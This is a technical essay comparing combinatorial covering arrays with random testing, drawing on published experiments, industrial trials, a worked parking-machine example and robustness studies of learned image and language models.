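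A small gap in coverage matters more when a program has many faults. If random tests cover 99% of the relevant combinations and there are *m* independent faults, the chance of finding them all is 0.99ᵐ, which is 37% for a hundred faults. The tests would still find 99 of the hundred on average, so the gap matters mainly to a team that can't tolerate even one missed fault.

### Experiments that disagree

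In *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*, Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004) planted faults in two applications and found no significant difference between covering arrays and random tests. Their random sets covered nearly as many combinations as the arrays. Kuhn and colleagues think this is because most parameters in the input models had few values. In one application, 16 of the 18 parameters had two values, and in the other, 18 of the 19 had two or three. Bryce and others also found little or no benefit from arrays in a study that used only two-valued parameters.

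The same review also lists four studies from 2001 to 2008 in which arrays found more faults than random tests. One of them, by Kobayashi and others, tested logical expressions, where every variable has two values. The arrays did better on average, but nearly half of the random sets did at least as well as the pairwise array.

Because of these conflicting results, Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison on the Siemens suite, a standard collection of small programs with known faults that includes the TCAS module. They added mutants to increase the number and variety of faults. In most cases the arrays did as well as random tests or better, and where random tests did better, the margin was very small. They concluded that the differences were less significant than one would probably have expected.

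NIST's own experiment used Simured, a program that simulates a network of computers. It has 14 parameters, and some settings cause the simulated network to deadlock. Kuhn and colleagues ran one array of each strength with five different numbers of data packets, and eight random sets of equal size for each of those. The table gives the number of deadlocks, averaged over the five packet counts:

| Strength | Tests | Covering array | Random tests |
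|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 161 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 11.7 |

In *Random vs. Combinatorial Methods for Discrete Event Simulation*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that random tests did significantly better than the pairwise array, that there was no significant difference at strength 3, and that the 4-way array did significantly better than random tests. They also stress that the 4-way array found 14 deadlocks every time, while the number found by the random sets varied a great deal.

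These results are much weaker evidence than the significance tests suggest. The array found 14 deadlocks every time because it was always the same 752 configurations. The significance test treats the five packet counts as five independent comparisons, but together they compare one array with many random sets. If random sets of 752 tests find 11.7 deadlocks on average, more than a quarter of them should find 14 or more. Likewise, more than half of random sets of 28 tests should find no deadlocks, as the pairwise array did. The experiment doesn't show convincingly that either method is better at any strength.

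It also counts deadlocks, which are failures rather than faults, and several of them could have the same cause. A covering array is guaranteed to include at least one test that triggers each fault within its strength, but it won't necessarily trigger the same fault more often than random tests do.

Kuhn and colleagues suggest that random tests did better than the pairwise array because they happened to cover more of the larger combinations, 50% of the 4-way ones against the array's 43%. Neither figure can be right for the parameters they list, which have 157,948 4-way combinations, because 28 tests contain at most 28,028 of them, or 18%. The general idea is still sound. A generator often reaches a point where some values in a test no longer matter for coverage, and if it fills them all with the same default, the array will contain fewer large combinations than it could. They advise filling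 such values at random, which adds no tests.

### The faults for which the choice matters

The failure rate of a fault is the share of possible tests that trigger it. *N* random tests find a fault with failure rate *θ* with probability 1 − (1 − *θ*)ᴺ. When *θ* is 5/*N*, this probability is over 99%, so a covering array of *N* tests can hardly improve on it. If there are no constraints on which values can be combined, any fault that the array is certain to find has a failure rate of at least 1/*N*. This is because the array must include every combination of values for the parameters involved in the fault, each in a different test, so *N* can't be smaller than the number of those combinations.

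For guaranteed detection, the choice between combinatorial and random testing matters for faults with failure rates between about 1/*N* and 5/*N*, where *N* is the number of tests. With 50 tests, that range is 2% to 10%. Both methods nearly always find faults above this range, and both find faults below it only by luck.

Constraints extend this range downward because they can make a valid pair of values much rarer than expected from the number of values. For example, JHipster's MongoDB fault affected 0.5% of configurations, well below 2.4%, which is 1/*N* for the 41-test pairwise array.

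A simulation study, *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* (2015), found the pattern the formula predicts. When the array's strength equalled the number of conditions a fault needed, the methods differed by only 10% to 30%. The difference was much smaller when the fault needed fewer conditions, and the array wasn't always better when the fault needed more.

The most extensive comparison is by Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Comparison of Combinatorial Testing, Random Testing and Adaptive Random Testing*. They used nine real programs, including the text-search tool grep, the web publishing system Drupal and the Linux kernel. Earlier comparisons had assumed that the tester knows all the parameters and constraints. Wu and colleagues varied both the share of each that the tester knew and the failure rate of the faults, which gave 1,683 scenarios.

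They also included adaptive random testing, which is meant to spread random tests more evenly. In the version that Qin and colleagues describe, the tester generates 30 random candidates for each new test and keeps the one that differs most from the tests already chosen.

Covering arrays did at least as well as both random testing and adaptive random testing in 98% of the scenarios, though ties were common. Adaptive random testing was comparable to the arrays in 96% of scenarios, but it could take up to 3.5 times as long to run on heavily constrained programs.

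As expected, the significant differences between methods appeared when failure rates were relatively low. Constraints also mattered, because an array built without them contains invalid tests that mask other combinations, so full coverage is no longer guaranteed. For a heavily constrained program whose constraints were unknown, Wu and colleagues found that a large set of random tests was as effective as the other methods and took much less computation to generate.

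The arrays might have a larger advantage on systems whose parameters have many values. Qin and colleagues reused eight of the input models, and their descriptions show that all 104 Linux parameters, all 68 of BusyBox's and all 47 of Drupal's have two values. Without constraints, an array of ten tests would cover every pair of values for 104 such parameters, but ten random tests would already cover 94% of the pairs, so the array could improve coverage only slightly.

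The study also understates the harm from missing parameters. When the tester's model left out a parameter, the tests used its default value, so they could never trigger a fault that needed another value. Wu and colleagues excluded such faults from the count. If a program has ten faults and four of them need an option that the tester overlooked, a method that finds the other six scores 100%, although it has found only 60% of the faults. The comparison between methods is still fair, because all three would miss the same four, but the scores don't measure how well any of them would do with an incomplete model.

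Recent work suggests that covering combinations helps detect faults, but it does not directly compare arrays with random tests. In 2026, Qin and colleagues generated 295,624 random and adaptive random test sets and found that the share of combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how many faults it detected. Size may explain part of this relationship, since the sets had 2 to 50 tests and larger sets tend to cover more combinations and detect more faults. For Linux, BusyBox and Drupal, the relationship also results partly from how faults were defined, because the researchers recorded each fault as one or more combinations of values and counted it as detected if a test contained one of them.

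Qin and colleagues also found that the faults supplied with five of the older benchmark programs had an average detection rate of 60%. They considered these faults too easy to detect, so they used mutants instead. Experiments with easily triggered faults will tend to find no difference between methods, whatever the merits of covering arrays.

The time and effort each test takes often matter more than these differences. If a program runs in milliseconds and a computer can check the output, the tester can run four times as many random tests and usually cover everything the array covers, plus many larger combinations. For ten two-valued parameters, 61 random tests cover about 86% of the 5-way combinations, while a 20-test array of strength 3 can't cover more than 63%. The array is the better choice if each test takes an hour or a person has to check the result. It is also better when the tester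 needs a guarantee that every pair was tested, since no fixed number of random tests provides one.

### Whether dividing the inputs gives confidence

An older and more general objection to systematic testing comes from work on partition testing, in which the tester divides all possible inputs into classes and tries at least one input from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared this with drawing the same number of inputs at random and found that the division helped surprisingly little.

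Suppose a program fails on one input in a thousand, and the tester divides the inputs into 50 equally large classes. Even if all the failures are in one class, only 5% of its inputs fail, so one test from each class has a 5% chance of finding a failure, compared with 4.9% for 50 random tests. If a whole class fails, one test per class is certain to find the failure, while 50 random tests find it 64% of the time. With many classes this figure approaches 63%, the same limit as for covering arrays.

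Hamlet and Taylor also ran simulations in which the classes had different sizes and failure rates. In their variations on an earlier model by Duran and Ntafos, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. In one case from the earlier work, 32 random tests were as good as 25 tests from separate classes. Partition testing gained a larger advantage only when some classes were small and had much higher failure rates than the rest. They therefore recommended dividing the inputs by where faults were suspected, with extra tests for code that was written by an inexperienced programmer, had failed before or was changed late in the project. They asked advocates of other divisions to show how their classes were connected to likely failures.

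The interaction rule offers such a connection, and NIST describes it as the key insight behind the method's effectiveness. Each pair of values defines a class of all the inputs that contain it. If exactly those two values trigger a fault, every input in the class fails. Hamlet and Taylor thought that testers could not achieve such perfect classes in practice because they would have to know the faults first. A covering array avoids this problem by including every pair. This takes few tests because the classes overlap, and each test of the 20-input device belongs to 190 of them. Hamlet and Taylor's calculations assume separate classes, so they don't apply directly here.

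This answers only part of the objection. The rule implies that some small combination probably triggers the fault, but not which one, so it gives the tester no reason to test one pair more heavily than another, whereas a programmer's suspicion might. The classes are also perfect only if each value in the input model represents inputs that the program handles the same way, which was not true near the altitude threshold in TCAS.

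The rule is least helpful for estimating reliability, which was Hamlet and Taylor's main concern. If all 180 tests of the device pass and the oracle is correct, they rule out faults that need only one or two of the chosen values. If the tests were also a random sample of ordinary use, they would show with 95% confidence that the program fails less than about 1.7% of the time. But the generator chose them to cover pairs, so they aren't such a sample and don't support that estimate.

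To claim more than the tests show, the tester has to assume that few faults need three or more conditions and that users seldom meet those conditions. In the failure reports, the share of faults that needed three or more ranged from 3% to 53%. Testing can measure the failure rate in use directly, but only with a very large number of inputs that resemble real use. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that about 4.6 million such tests must run without a failure to give 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs.

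## What testers must still know: evidence from industrial use

Most companies have testers who write tests by hand, so they need to compare a covering array with those tests, rather than with random ones, to learn whether it finds more bugs.

*Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) reports on ten projects at six companies. In each project, two small teams tested the same commercial application at the same time, while it was still in development. One team worked as usual, deriving tests manually from the requirements and from use cases sketched on whiteboards, while the other used a tool to generate pairwise tests. On average, the pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. In all ten projects they found every defect the manual team found, and in five they found additional ones.

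The two averages imply that the pairwise teams spent about half as many hours, so more of their gain came from saving time than from finding extra defects. The article calls its measure test execution productivity, which suggests that the hours exclude time spent listing parameters and values.

Justin Hunter, who ran the comparison, had led combinatorial testing at the consultancy Accenture. By the time of publication he headed Hexawise, which sells a combinatorial testing tool. The article reports only averages and doesn't explain how Hunter chose the projects or assigned testers to teams. It describes the projects as proofs of concept, and a company that agrees to one may already be unhappy with its manual tests.

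The comparison also can't show which part of the method helped. The pairwise teams listed the parameters and their values, then used an algorithm to combine them into tests. Random tests drawn from the same list would probably have covered most of the pairs too, as they did in the earlier comparisons. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from writing the list, which makes a team consider every setting. A third team using the same list with random tests could have shown how much the algorithm added.

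The European research project MegaMart2 compared pairwise tests with manual tests by engineers at Bombardier, using train-control programs with planted faults. The manual tests did better for 36% of the programs, and the pairwise tests did at least as well for the rest. Engineers who know a program can write a test that waits for a timer to run out, but a plain table of input values doesn't specify when to wait.

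The aerospace company Lockheed Martin ran eight pilot projects over two years under a research agreement with NIST. Their subjects included engine failure modes, electronic warfare and the commands of a digital system. According to the poster *Introducing Combinatorial Testing in a Large Organization*, some teams found significant bugs that nobody had detected before. Others saw no significant improvement, and many engineers were reluctant to adopt the method.

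Accounts of the savings differ. NIST's *Industrial Case Studies*, a list of published applications, quotes the original article's "initial estimate" that the method can cut the cost of planning and designing tests by up to 20% if a programme adopts it early. The poster gives an estimate of roughly 20% of testing cost. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports a 20% reduction in testing cost without calling it an estimate. All three also report 20% to 50% better test coverage, but none defines coverage. If it means combinations of values, a tool designed to cover combinations would improve it almost by definition.

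NIST's list also includes a 2016 study in which Li and colleagues used combinatorial testing on three real systems over two months. They found about three times as many bugs as conventional testing had, in a quarter of the time. But other people had done the conventional testing earlier, so the testers differed as well as the method.

Based on these trials, the method probably benefits many teams. But the trials provide little evidence of how much the testers had to know before they could use it.

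### Building an input model

A parking garage's payment machine might follow these rules. Stays of up to 30 minutes are free. Longer stays cost 3 dollars for each started hour, up to 20 dollars. Motorcycles pay half the car rate. Cars with a resident's permit park free, and motorcycles can't have permits. Drivers pay by cash or card.

The tester first chooses the parameters: length of stay, vehicle, permit and payment method. Suppose the program calculates the length of stay by subtracting the entry time from the exit time, and ignores the date. If a driver arrives at 23:00 and leaves at 01:00, the program calculates a stay of minus 22 hours and charges nothing. No test will reveal this fault if every test uses a stay that starts at 09:00 and ends the same day.

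Next, the tester divides the length of stay into the three classes that the rules suggest: free stays, stays charged by the hour, and stays that reach the maximum. The tester picks 20 minutes, 2 hours and 10 hours, which makes 24 combinations with the other parameters. Seven started hours would cost 21 dollars, which is more than the maximum, so the maximum should apply to every stay longer than six hours. Suppose the programmer made it apply only from the eighth started hour. A driver who stays six and a half hours then pays 21 dollars, but all 24 combinations give the right price.

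The tester then adds the constraint that motorcycles can't have permits, which removes six combinations and leaves 18. But the machine might wrongly accept a permit from a motorcyclist, and the constraint removes every test that could show this.

Finally, the tester works out the expected prices. A driver pays the maximum of 20 dollars to park a car for ten hours, so a motorcyclist should pay 10. Suppose the programmer halves the hourly total before applying the maximum. Ten hours cost 30 dollars at the hourly rate, and half of that is 15, which is below the maximum, so the program charges the motorcyclist 15. If the tester misreads the rule in the same way, the test passes even though the table covers the faulty pair of values and the program gives the wrong price.

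Each of these four faults takes at most three conditions to trigger. Raising the strength would not help, because the tester could run all 18 combinations and still miss all four faults.

Real projects have similar faults. Fögen and Lichter found that 51 of the 212 countable failures in the insurance system concerned invalid input. In 22 of these, the check for an abnormal situation was wrong or missing. For example, the system accepted bank transfer as a payment method when the customer had given no bank details. A tester who excluded that combination as impossible would not have tested it.

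Testing several invalid values together can hide faults too. When a user entered an unknown title, such as a misspelled "Mrs", the insurance system reported an error in the family name. If the test had also contained an invalid family name, the error message would have looked correct.

### Conditions nobody lists

Kuhn and Reilly worried most that testers have to list the triggering conditions from the specification, because almost every condition in the Mozilla reports appeared in only one report.

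Listing the right conditions before anyone has reported the bugs is harder than generating the tests. The 180 or so Mozilla failures in the earlier table involved about 370 conditions in total. If nearly all of them were different, a model that could catch these failures would need more than 300 entries. A generator can handle that many, since NIST has produced test sets for over 2,000 parameters. If each condition could be either on or off, and any of them could occur together, 12 tests would cover every pair of 370 conditions. About 135 would cover every triple, which would be enough for 95% of the failures.

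A specification is a limited guide here because it describes what a program should do, and midnight doesn't appear in the parking rules. Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose work is also in NIST's list, start instead from an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has some property, for example that a Mars rover won't tip over. The argument has to include its assumptions about the environment and how people operate the system, and the researchers derive the conditions to test from those. This should produce a better list of test conditions, but only if the people who write it understand rovers.

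Even experts can leave parameters out of a test model. In *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, Czerwonka modelled four Windows command-line programs for Microsoft Research. The model of `fc`, which compares files, has 11 parameters, but none for the option that sets how many consecutive lines must match after a mismatch. The paper reprints help text that lists this option, yet describes the model as covering every argument a user can provide.

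Czerwonka generated 100 test sets of each strength from 1 to 5 for each program and measured branch coverage, the share of the program's branches that the tests took. The table gives the median number of tests and the highest branch coverage that any of the 100 sets reached:

| Program | Pairwise tests | Branch coverage | 5-way tests | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `attrib` | 16 | 60.1% | 363 | 63.3% |
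| `fc` | 81 | 68.1% | 3,607 | 68.1% |
| `find` | 72 | 54.5% | 656 | 54.5% |
| `findstr` | 126 | 60.9% | 10,669 | 60.9% |

For three of the four programs, testing 5-way combinations instead of pairs reached no further branches, although it took 9 to 85 times as many tests. Czerwonka had not modelled invalid inputs or the programs' runtime environment, which probably explains many of the branches that no test reached.

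NIST recommends using branch coverage to check an input model. It bases this on the result that tests take every branch if *M* + *B* > 1, where *M* is the share of *t*-way combinations that the tests cover and *B* is the smallest share that triggers any one branch. For example, if a program takes a branch only when two switches are both on, one of the four possible settings triggers it, so tests that cover more than three-quarters of the settings must include that one. A covering array has *M* = 1, so if it misses a branch that depends on at most *t* parameters, nothing in the model triggers that branch. NIST concludes that the tester should revise the model when branch coverage is well below 100%.

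One of Czerwonka's results may reflect such a gap. All 100 pairwise test sets for `findstr` covered at least 59% of the branches, but two of the three-way sets covered only 41%. A three-way set also contains every pair, so it should cover every branch that depends on two modelled parameters. Something outside the model, such as the state of the machine during those runs, probably caused the difference. Czerwonka does not determine the cause and advises testers to try several sets of the same strength.

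Measuring branch coverage requires access to the program's internals, so a tester who follows NIST's advice is no longer doing pure black-box testing. Branch coverage also can't reveal missing code. The parking program has no branch for stays that cross midnight, so the tests could take every branch in the program and still miss that fault.

### Timing and environment

Some conditions are hard to control even when the tester knows about them. Kacker and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bugs. Bohrbugs depend only on direct factors, such as the input, and are often easy to reproduce. Mandelbugs also depend on at least one indirect factor, such as timing or the state of the operating system. The researchers conclude that combinatorial testing can find Mandelbugs with high assurance if the indirect factors are present during testing.

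Reproducing the conditions that trigger a fault can be difficult. Nearly half of the Linux concurrency bugs described earlier could not appear in the virtual machines used for automated testing, whatever inputs the testers chose. Of the 38 insurance failures that depended on timing or order, Fögen and Lichter attribute three to other systems that didn't respond in time. Those three would never occur in a test laboratory where every connected system responds in time.

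An indirect factor may also be present but outside the tester's control. Suppose a fault needs two particular settings and a coincidence of timing that occurs in one run in 50. A pairwise array guarantees at least one test with both settings, but if there is only one, it has a 2% chance of failing each time it is run. Running the whole array 50 times raises the chance to 64%. Such failures can look random to users. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability*, give the example of Mars Pathfinder, which reset itself at seemingly unpredictable times after landing until engineers worked out the cause.

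Testers can turn many such conditions into ordinary parameters once they know about them. One failure in insurance software occurred when a user opened a customer's details, edited the birthday, pressed cancel, and edited the birthday again. A tester could add a parameter for whether the user has already cancelled an edit, and any covering array would then include it. But it is easiest to think of that parameter after seeing the bug.

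### Knowing the right answer

A test that triggers a failure is useful only if someone or something recognises it. Kuhn and colleagues describe three kinds of oracle for combinatorial tests, each requiring a different amount of knowledge.

The easiest way to judge a test's result is to check whether the program crashes. Testers need to know almost nothing about the program's purpose to do this, since a crash is wrong whatever the program was meant to compute. Kuhn and colleagues compare it to a disciplined form of fuzz testing, in which testers send a program random inputs. But this check would miss all four faults in the parking machine, because none of them causes a crash.

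Programmers can also add assertions, which are statements in the code that must be true whenever the program reaches them. An assertion that no stay has a negative length would catch the midnight fault if a test included a stay past midnight. An assertion that no price exceeds 20 dollars would catch the 21-dollar charge. Neither would detect that a motorcyclist has paid 15 dollars instead of 10, because 15 dollars is a plausible price. In an experiment with smart cards, combinatorial tests found 80% to 90% of the errors when assertions served as an incomplete specification.

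The most thorough oracle is a formal model of the program, which supplies the expected output for every test. The tester claims that a certain combination of inputs never occurs. A model checker, a tool that explores all the states of the model, then produces a counterexample, which is a complete test because it contains both the combination and the expected output. For the TCAS module, writing the model took time and expertise in formal methods, but generating and running 17,000 tests then took a few minutes.

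A trial at Collins Aerospace shows that this can work for larger systems. According to NIST's list, engineers applied automated combinatorial testing to parts of an avionics system with 196,000 lines of code. They generated 47,040 tests with expected outputs in 75 seconds, ran and analysed them in 2.6 hours, and detected every planted defect. However, the defects were planted only in the program, not in the source of the expected outputs. If both had contained the same misunderstanding, as with the motorcycle price, the tests would have passed.

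Testers can sometimes do without expected outputs by comparing the results of tests that should agree, and NIST lists oracle-free testing as a research area. A tester of the parking machine who tried two lengths of stay from the same class, say six and a half hours and ten, would see prices of 21 and 20 dollars and know that one was wrong. The mismatch would also show that the classes needed to be checked. But a tester who had misread the rule would not find the motorcycle fault this way. The machine charges a motorcyclist 15 dollars for ten hours and 18 for twelve, and only a tester who knew that both stays had reached the maximum would recognise that these prices should be equal.

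Fögen and Lichter found that in 19 of the 51 failures with invalid input, the insurance system detected a problem but reported the wrong one. For example, it reported a misspelled last name when the first name was misspelled. A tester who checked only that the system rejected the input would have missed all 19 failures.

### The case against pairwise testing

In *Pairwise Testing*, Bach and Schroeder (2006) call the technique "a best practice that isn't". They do not oppose testing combinations, which Bach describes as one of his favourite things, but he thinks serious testers have to debunk the hype around pairwise testing.

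DevelopSense's *Pairwise Testing* (2007), a blog post by the tester Michael Bolton, gives an example of the harm such hype can do. Bolton had spent a long time working out the variables and preparing pairwise tables for a project that was a year behind schedule. A senior manager looked at a table and said it would impress the auditors. Bolton then realised that he had not yet used the product. When he did, he found so many serious problems that the pairwise tests were a waste of time at that stage. He credits Bach and Schroeder with a much more nuanced account than his own from 2004.

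A reader who replied to the post defended pairwise tests as a way to explore a risk, but worried that testers often enter the values and stop there. If they don't continue to the calculations or decisions that the combination might affect, they count the pair as covered without testing its effects.

Pairwise tables also don't reflect how people use a program. An article on HackerNoon, a technology site, argues that if 95% of users never change the default settings, the tests should concentrate on settings at or near the defaults. In a pairwise array for the device with 20 inputs of ten values, each input has its default value in roughly one test in ten. A typical test therefore has only about two inputs at their defaults, and hardly any test resembles ordinary use. With 181 tests instead of 180, the tester could try the default settings and every change to a single setting. These tests would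 cover only 19% of the pairs, but they would include the pairs that most users meet.

NIST's researchers accept part of this criticism. NIST states that testing all pairs is not enough and recommends 4-way to 6-way coverage for strong assurance. In their tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues warn about poorly chosen classes, timing, and faults whose effects don't reach the output. Testing at higher strength finds faults that need more conditions, but it doesn't help with these other problems, and it gives the oracle more results to check.

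Coverage measurement is a better answer to the objection about defaults. A NIST tool calculates which combinations an existing set of tests covers, so a team can keep the tests its experts wrote, including those for ordinary use, and add only what is missing. Hand-written tests sometimes cover many combinations already. NIST reports that conventionally designed tests for a spacecraft control system covered 94% of pairs, 83% of triples and 54% of 5-way combinations. However, these percentages only measure coverage of an input model, and the parking machine's 18 tests would score 100%.

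### Which knowledge an array can replace

With a covering array, a tester doesn't need to know which parameters interact inside the program. The 20-input device has 190 pairs of inputs. A programmer might know that only a few of those pairs affect the same calculation, but the tester can cover all 190 without knowing which ones. This is useful when the code is unavailable or too large for anyone to know well.

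A Lockheed Martin study of the F-16 fighter suggests that combinatorial testing can save a lot of expert work. An expert had earlier found the combinations of conditions that isolated a problem with the aircraft's ventral fins, the small fins under its tail, and tested a solution. According to the summary in NIST's list, that work was expensive and slow and required highly specialised knowledge. The researchers then constructed combinatorial tests that could have replicated the expert's test programme without the expert's help.

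But they did this after the expert had solved the problem and the relevant factors were known. An engineer facing the problem for the first time could have used a covering array to avoid guessing which factors to combine, but would still have had to think of those factors, choose flight conditions at which the problem would appear, and recognise it in the measurements.

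## Whether failures of learned models involve few factors

The failure reports and the avionics branches all come from programs that people wrote. A learned model, such as a neural network that labels photographs, gets its behaviour from training on examples. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, contrast the explicit control logic of ordinary software with the decisions implicit in a model's numerical parameters. The best explanation of the interaction rule, that branches in code seldom use more than a few variables, therefore doesn't apply to learned models. An image classifier has no hand-written branches and puts all the pixels through long chains of multiplications and additions, where any pixel can affect the answer.

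Interaction testing also needs a short list of parameters, which the raw inputs of a learned model don't provide. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. A pairwise array for them would need at least 65,536 test images, nearly all of which would look like static. Researchers therefore start from existing photographs or questions and distort them in ways they can name, such as blurring a photograph or adding typing errors to a question. Each kind of distortion is a parameter, and its possible strengths are the values.

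Even with such a list, a learned model can fail when none of the listed conditions holds. A classifier that labels 94.7% of undistorted photos correctly still mislabels 53 in every thousand. Developers rarely fix these errors one at a time, and instead retrain the model and track its error rate. The interaction rule could therefore hold for average accuracy under combined distortions, for failures on individual inputs, for both or for neither.

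### Average accuracy

In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried to predict a model's accuracy under three or four combined distortions from its accuracy under one or two. They used five trained models, which recognised handwritten digits, small photographs, objects in street scenes, traffic signs, and pairs of questions with the same meaning. Each model had its own four distortions, each applied at five strengths. The distortions were darkening, video transmission errors, blur and overexposure for traffic signs, and synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation for questions.

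Their tool, TestifAI, predicts a robustness score, which is the share of all test inputs that the model gets right when every input has the same combination of distortions. Each of the three distortions can be absent or have one of five strengths, which gives 216 combinations. One of these has no distortion, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. TestifAI tests the model on the 91 combinations with at most two distortions and predicts the scores for the other 125.

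If the distortions acted independently, the score for a combination would be the product of the scores for its single distortions. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give 0.504 for all three together. A statistical test on the pairs can show whether this holds. It often won't, so TestifAI trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the right and wrong answers from the 91 combinations.

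Arif and colleagues then ran every combination to check the predictions. They report an aggregate error below 7% with 60% to 80% fewer model runs. Skipping the 125 triple combinations saves 58% of the runs. Ending each test once its score had settled raised the saving to between 62% and 83% for the four image tasks, but not for the language task. With four distortions, tests that combine at most two of them make up 171 of the 1,296 combinations, and the average error was comparable.

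The predictions were less accurate where combinations matter most. More than 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the true ones, but this includes the 91 combinations used for training. If all of those were within 0.1, up to 17% of the unseen combinations could have been off by more. For the 27 combinations with all three distortions at strength 3 or above, the error in the average score reached 0.109. The forest probably overestimates accuracy there, because a decision tree predicts an average of training scores. Its prediction for three distortions can't fall below the lowest of those scores, while actual accuracy kept falling as distortions accumulated.

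Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's predictions may be wrong when three distortions together have an effect that no pair reveals, and they suggest also running some combinations of three. Still, training on the tests with the fewest distortions gave better predictions than training on the same number of randomly chosen tests, which is good evidence that single distortions and pairs account for most of the average effect.

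An average score is little guide to how many conditions individual failures need, though. Suppose a model labels 1,000 photos correctly. Blur alone makes it fail on 100 of them, brightness alone also on 100, and the two together on 190. The scores are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.81, and the third is exactly the product of the first two. If the two sets of 100 failures have ten photos in common, and the combination breaks only the 190 photos in either set, then no failure needs both distortions. But blur and brightness could also break the same 100 photos, and the combination those 100 plus 90 more. Those 90 would fail only under both distortions, so testing one distortion at a time would miss them.

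### Individual questions

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tracked individual inputs. They asked four vision-language models 1,500 questions about photos. They changed each photo in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways (typing errors, neighbouring keys, characters that scanning software confuses, spacing and capitals). Each change had four strengths, which gives 20 changes to the photo alone, 20 to the question alone and 400 to both. The models produced 2.6 million answers.

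On average, the effects of the two changes simply add up. The single-change column below averages over photo and question changes, so doubling the loss in that column should give the loss from changing both. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No change | One change | Joint change, predicted | Joint change, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.33 | 40.00 | 38.67 | 38.58 |
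| LLaVA | 69.13 | 67.90 | 66.67 | 66.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.47 | 69.38 | 67.29 | 67.28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.60 | 74.28 | 72.96 | 72.96 |

The predictions are within 0.1 percentage points for all four models. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that joint testing adds nothing.

Wan and Wang then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without changes and under all 40 single changes:

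| Model | Questions that passed | Share that failed some joint change | Share of joint tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61% | 1.0% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 29% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 26% | 0.4% |

The last two columns differ so much because a model fails only a few of the 400 joint tests for each affected question, about seven on average for the Qwen models. For one question, Qwen2.5-VL gave the correct answer, "black", when the photo was slightly blurred and again when the question contained a few confused characters, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made together. Only four of the 400 joint changes to this question caused a failure, and none of the four was at full strength.

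Testing only the strongest changes therefore misses some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 full-strength combinations, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed at least one weaker combination. A stronger change here isn't simply more of a weaker one, because each strength alters different letters, and a brightness change can lighten the photo at one strength and darken it at the next.

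The complete results also allowed Wan and Wang to compare ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. The table gives the percentage of affected questions that each method found:

| Model | Random | Pairwise array | Strongest first | Order learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46 | 51 | 61 | 66 |
| LLaVA | 40 | 55 | 68 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43 | 53 | 65 | 80 |
| Qwen3-VL | 44 | 57 | 68 | 80 |

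The four parameters of the pairwise arrays were the kind and strength of the photo change and the kind and strength of the question change. Covering every pair of values takes 25 tests, and at most four of those can have both changes at full strength, because an array spreads its tests across all strengths. Wan and Wang tried 64 arrays, and even the best found fewer affected questions than testing the strongest changes first.

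The learned order ranks the 400 joint changes by how often they made the other three models fail on other photos. This is the kind of knowledge about likely failures that Hamlet and Taylor wanted testers to use. Acquiring it from scratch takes 327,000 to 420,000 model runs, but a developer who tested earlier models this way already has it.

These are small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the percentages could be quite different for larger ones.

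### How many conditions the failures need

If particular values of two of the four settings, such as blur together with neighbouring-key errors, always made a question fail, every pairwise array would find that question. The least successful array missed 59% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 53% for Qwen3-VL, so at least those shares fail only when three or all four settings have particular values. In the reports on ordinary software, between 3% and 53% of failures needed three or more conditions.

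That comparison is unfair to the models in two ways. First, Wan and Wang had already removed every question that failed under a single change, much as testing removes the easy faults from a program. Second, a weak edit can leave a short question unchanged, so a failure may require a certain strength setting only because a weaker edit would not alter the text. A tester who listed the altered letters as a parameter might count fewer conditions, or more.

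The experiment can't test NIST's limit of six, because with four parameters no failure can need more than four conditions. The question is arguably a fifth parameter, since the same joint change breaks one question and not another. It has 1,500 values here, so an array needs at least 7,500 tests to cover every pair of values, 37,500 to cover every triple, and 150,000 to cover every 4-way combination. The 3-way array amounts to giving each question its own pairwise array, which is the approach that missed so many affected questions.

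In real use, the question is a factor with countless values, most of which never recur. When JHipster's developers fixed the combination of MongoDB and social login, the fix applied to every user, but a model's failure on one question with a blurred photo and confused characters is weak evidence of how it will handle the next question. The failure rate for a combination of changes does carry over to new questions. Blur combined with neighbouring-key errors was the riskiest combination for both Qwen models, causing failures in 4.0% and 2.4% of the cases where the model had passed each change separately.

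There is a more basic reason to doubt that a small limit applies to learned models. A classifier scores each possible answer and gives the one with the highest score. Suppose the correct answer for one photo leads by 10 points, and each of 20 possible distortions reduces the lead by 1.1 points, regardless of the others. The model fails only when at least ten distortions are present, so the failure has an FTFI number of 10 even though the distortions don't interact in their effect on the score. Another photo, with a lead of one point, fails under any single distortion. The number of conditions then depends mainly on how close each input is to the point where the answer changes. In this example the tester could find the failure by switching on all 20 distortions at once, which may partly explain why testing the strongest changes first did better than pairwise arrays.

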